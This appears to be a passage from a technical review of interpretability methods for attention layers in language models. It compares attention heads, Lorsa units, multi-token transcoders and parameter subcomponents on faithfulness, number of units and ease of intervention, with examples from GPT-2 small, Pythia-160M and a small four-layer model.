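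Luger and colleagues describe a related method called multi-token transcoders. These also learn a large set of features that each read one direction and write one direction, with few active at once. But each feature mixes the attention patterns of the model's own heads instead of learning a new one. For example, a feature could use 70% of one head's pattern and 30% of another's. Sparse autoencoders differ from both methods because they decompose the output that the heads have already produced.

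Keeping the original patterns ties the features more closely to what the model does. But if one head attends to two things for unrelated reasons, the original pattern contains both, and only the directions a feature reads can separate them. Lorsa can learn a separate pattern for each, but those patterns may not exist in the model. Luger and colleagues compare the designs of these methods but not how accurately they reconstruct a layer.

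### Decomposing the model's parameters

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the model's own weights instead of training a replacement for them. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then sets the strength of each subcomponent to a value between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

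The method tests many combinations because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction. A method that only removed all the subcomponents it judged unimportant at once could wrongly dismiss both. Some combinations are random, and a search chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

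The method decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each into about 10,000 subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were important at any one position. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent at full strength and 2.84 with the unimportant ones randomly weakened. With only the important ones kept, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff.

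The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training computation, and 3.02 after 8%, so these differences are larger than they look. The decomposition also becomes much less accurate under long searches for damaging combinations of subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25.3 after 160, so some subcomponents with low estimated importance must matter in combination.

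In the second attention layer, L1, the method found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, most of which have weight in all six heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important at more than 96% of positions, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing their joint contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them substantially. This was the only query subcomponent whose removal from the model greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

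The same query subcomponent works with a different key subcomponent to attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks. L1H4 does this over long distances, while L1H0 and L1H5 attend only a few tokens back. The heads in this layer partly apply the same matching rule at different distances.

Some subcomponents are less widely distributed across heads. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key subcomponent for "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". Nearly all of this interaction takes place in L1H3, with a little in L1H5. The head would be a reasonable unit for this behaviour, though not for attention to the previous token.

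### Whether real models have attention superposition

Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real large language model when they published HeadVis in May 2026. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide where to break a line don't qualify, because each can be interpreted on its own. Researchers have built toy models with attention superposition, including one that fits five attention behaviours into two heads, but Luger and colleagues think these models may not reflect what happens in real heads.

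He et al. offer indirect evidence. For each Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M, they calculated how many of the original heads account for 90% of the unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and the rest needed more. These figures are from an appendix; the main text instead gives about 25% as the share of units spread over several heads. One unit, which predicts "you" by induction, draws almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7.

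This example doesn't fully meet what Luger and colleagues want, because both of those heads are recognisable induction heads. The count is also of units that He and colleagues trained, so a unit that combines two heads may reflect how Lorsa divides up the layer rather than how the model does.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published online a day after HeadVis, has stronger evidence because it reports interventions on the original model. Several heads in that model are clearly involved in attending to the previous token. Still, L1H1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so a researcher could find the behaviour by looking at that head alone. The result shows that a behaviour can be spread over several heads of a small model, but not that it can be undetectable in each head individually.

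The paper also suggests why the behaviour may be spread across several heads. The heads that attend to the previous token read mostly different directions at that token's position, so together they may move more information than one head of width 128 could. The measured differences are small, and the paper treats this explanation as tentative.

### Copying in many pieces

Sparse autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa share a drawback, because each of their features writes along only one direction. An induction head can copy almost any token, and different tokens need different output directions, so these methods have to split copying into many features. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found separate induction units for "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Succession has the same problem, since "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2" require different outputs.

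The pieces can still be informative. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three Lorsa units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. This shows how the model may represent the number, a detail that the description "copies the first number" leaves out. But a reader who saw only the list of units would have to work out that they belong to a single copying operation.

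Luger and colleagues argue that copying and succession may be easier to understand as single behaviours with many output directions. The answer-selection head may be an example, because the content it copies varies too much to fit in one direction. They suggest that most attention features might need only two to six dimensions, but some might need nearly the full width of a head. Results from He and colleagues also suggest that units need many dimensions, at least to determine where they attend, because Lorsa's performance dropped sharply when its queries and keys were narrower than those of the original heads.

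Subcomponents of the parameters are also rank-one, and the second attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model uses 226 of them for values alone. However, the number in use stayed about the same when the team allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, which suggests that the method doesn't split a behaviour further simply because more are available. The method can also group subcomponents into larger components, though the team seldom did this.

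### The case for keeping the head

Heads are part of the original model, so L10H7 has the same weights for everyone who downloads GPT-2 small, while a Lorsa unit exists only in the particular replacement layer that was trained. Training a Lorsa layer takes a lot of compute because it has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it imitates, and most of its units end up inactive.

Heads also need no reconstruction, because their outputs add up to the layer's output. A researcher who uses Lorsa has to consider whether the behaviour of interest lies in the 11% that Lorsa doesn't reconstruct. Comparing Lorsa with a sparse autoencoder doesn't settle this, because both may miss the same things. He and colleagues found that the two methods tend to make larger errors on the same tokens and in similar directions.

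Splitting a head may also lose part of its function. Suppose a head gives a score of 6 to a name, 3 to a pronoun and 0 to each of 20 other tokens. If both the name and the pronoun are present, the name gets 91% of the attention and the pronoun less than 5%. Without the name, the pronoun gets 50%. The head therefore attends mostly to a name if there is one, and otherwise to a pronoun. This priority rule depends on both scores entering the same softmax. Two separate units, one for names and one for pronouns, would both respond when both words were present. Luger and colleagues raise the possibility of such rules but don't know how often heads use them.

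Dividing a layer into heads is exact, but this is a limited advantage, because any division of the layer's weights into parts that add up to the whole is also exact, even a random one. Exactness shows that the description leaves nothing out, but not that its parts are meaningful.

### Comparing the units

The table compares the units on how faithfully they reproduce the model, how many there are to describe, and how easily a researcher can change one. The figures come from different models and measures, so they can't be used to rank the units.

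| Unit | Faithfulness | Size of description | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Exact | 144 in GPT-2 small, but one head may need several descriptions | Remove or replace one output, with no training |
| Singular direction | Exact with all directions; KL divergence of 0.21 with 9% of them on the John and Mary task | 64 in each QK circuit of GPT-2 small | Change one strength, after training masks to find the relevant directions |
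| Virtual head | Exact if attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, but leaves out MLP layers | 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small | Path patching |
| Heads with shared keys and values | Exact | Eight groups per layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 | Changing a shared key or value affects every head in the group |
| Lorsa unit | Misses about 11% of the variance | About 6,000 per layer in Pythia-160M, with 64 active at a time | Remove one unit from the trained replacement |
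| Multi-token transcoder feature | Approximate | More features than the layer has dimensions, with few active at a time | Remove one feature from the trained replacement |
| Parameter subcomponent | Loss of 2.72 with all of them and up to 3.02 with only the important ones, compared with 2.71 | About 10,000 in a four-layer model, with 205 important per position | Edit the model's own weights, after training the decomposition |

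A short description can also seem more faithful to the model than it is. For "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 by themselves, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the other subcomponents were restored at the most damaging strengths a search found. A set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test.

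The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they don't include the parts of the model that suppress other answers. Circuits made of heads have a similar weakness, since Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit matched the model's usual performance but not its response to some kinds of damage. The masks for singular directions haven't been tested adversarially in this way, so their faithfulness scores may also be too favourable.

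Luger and colleagues recommend trying the decomposition methods on a few early heads that researchers understand well. The line-width head would be a good test because it attends to years, word pieces and line breaks, and a successful method should assign each of these behaviors to a separate unit.
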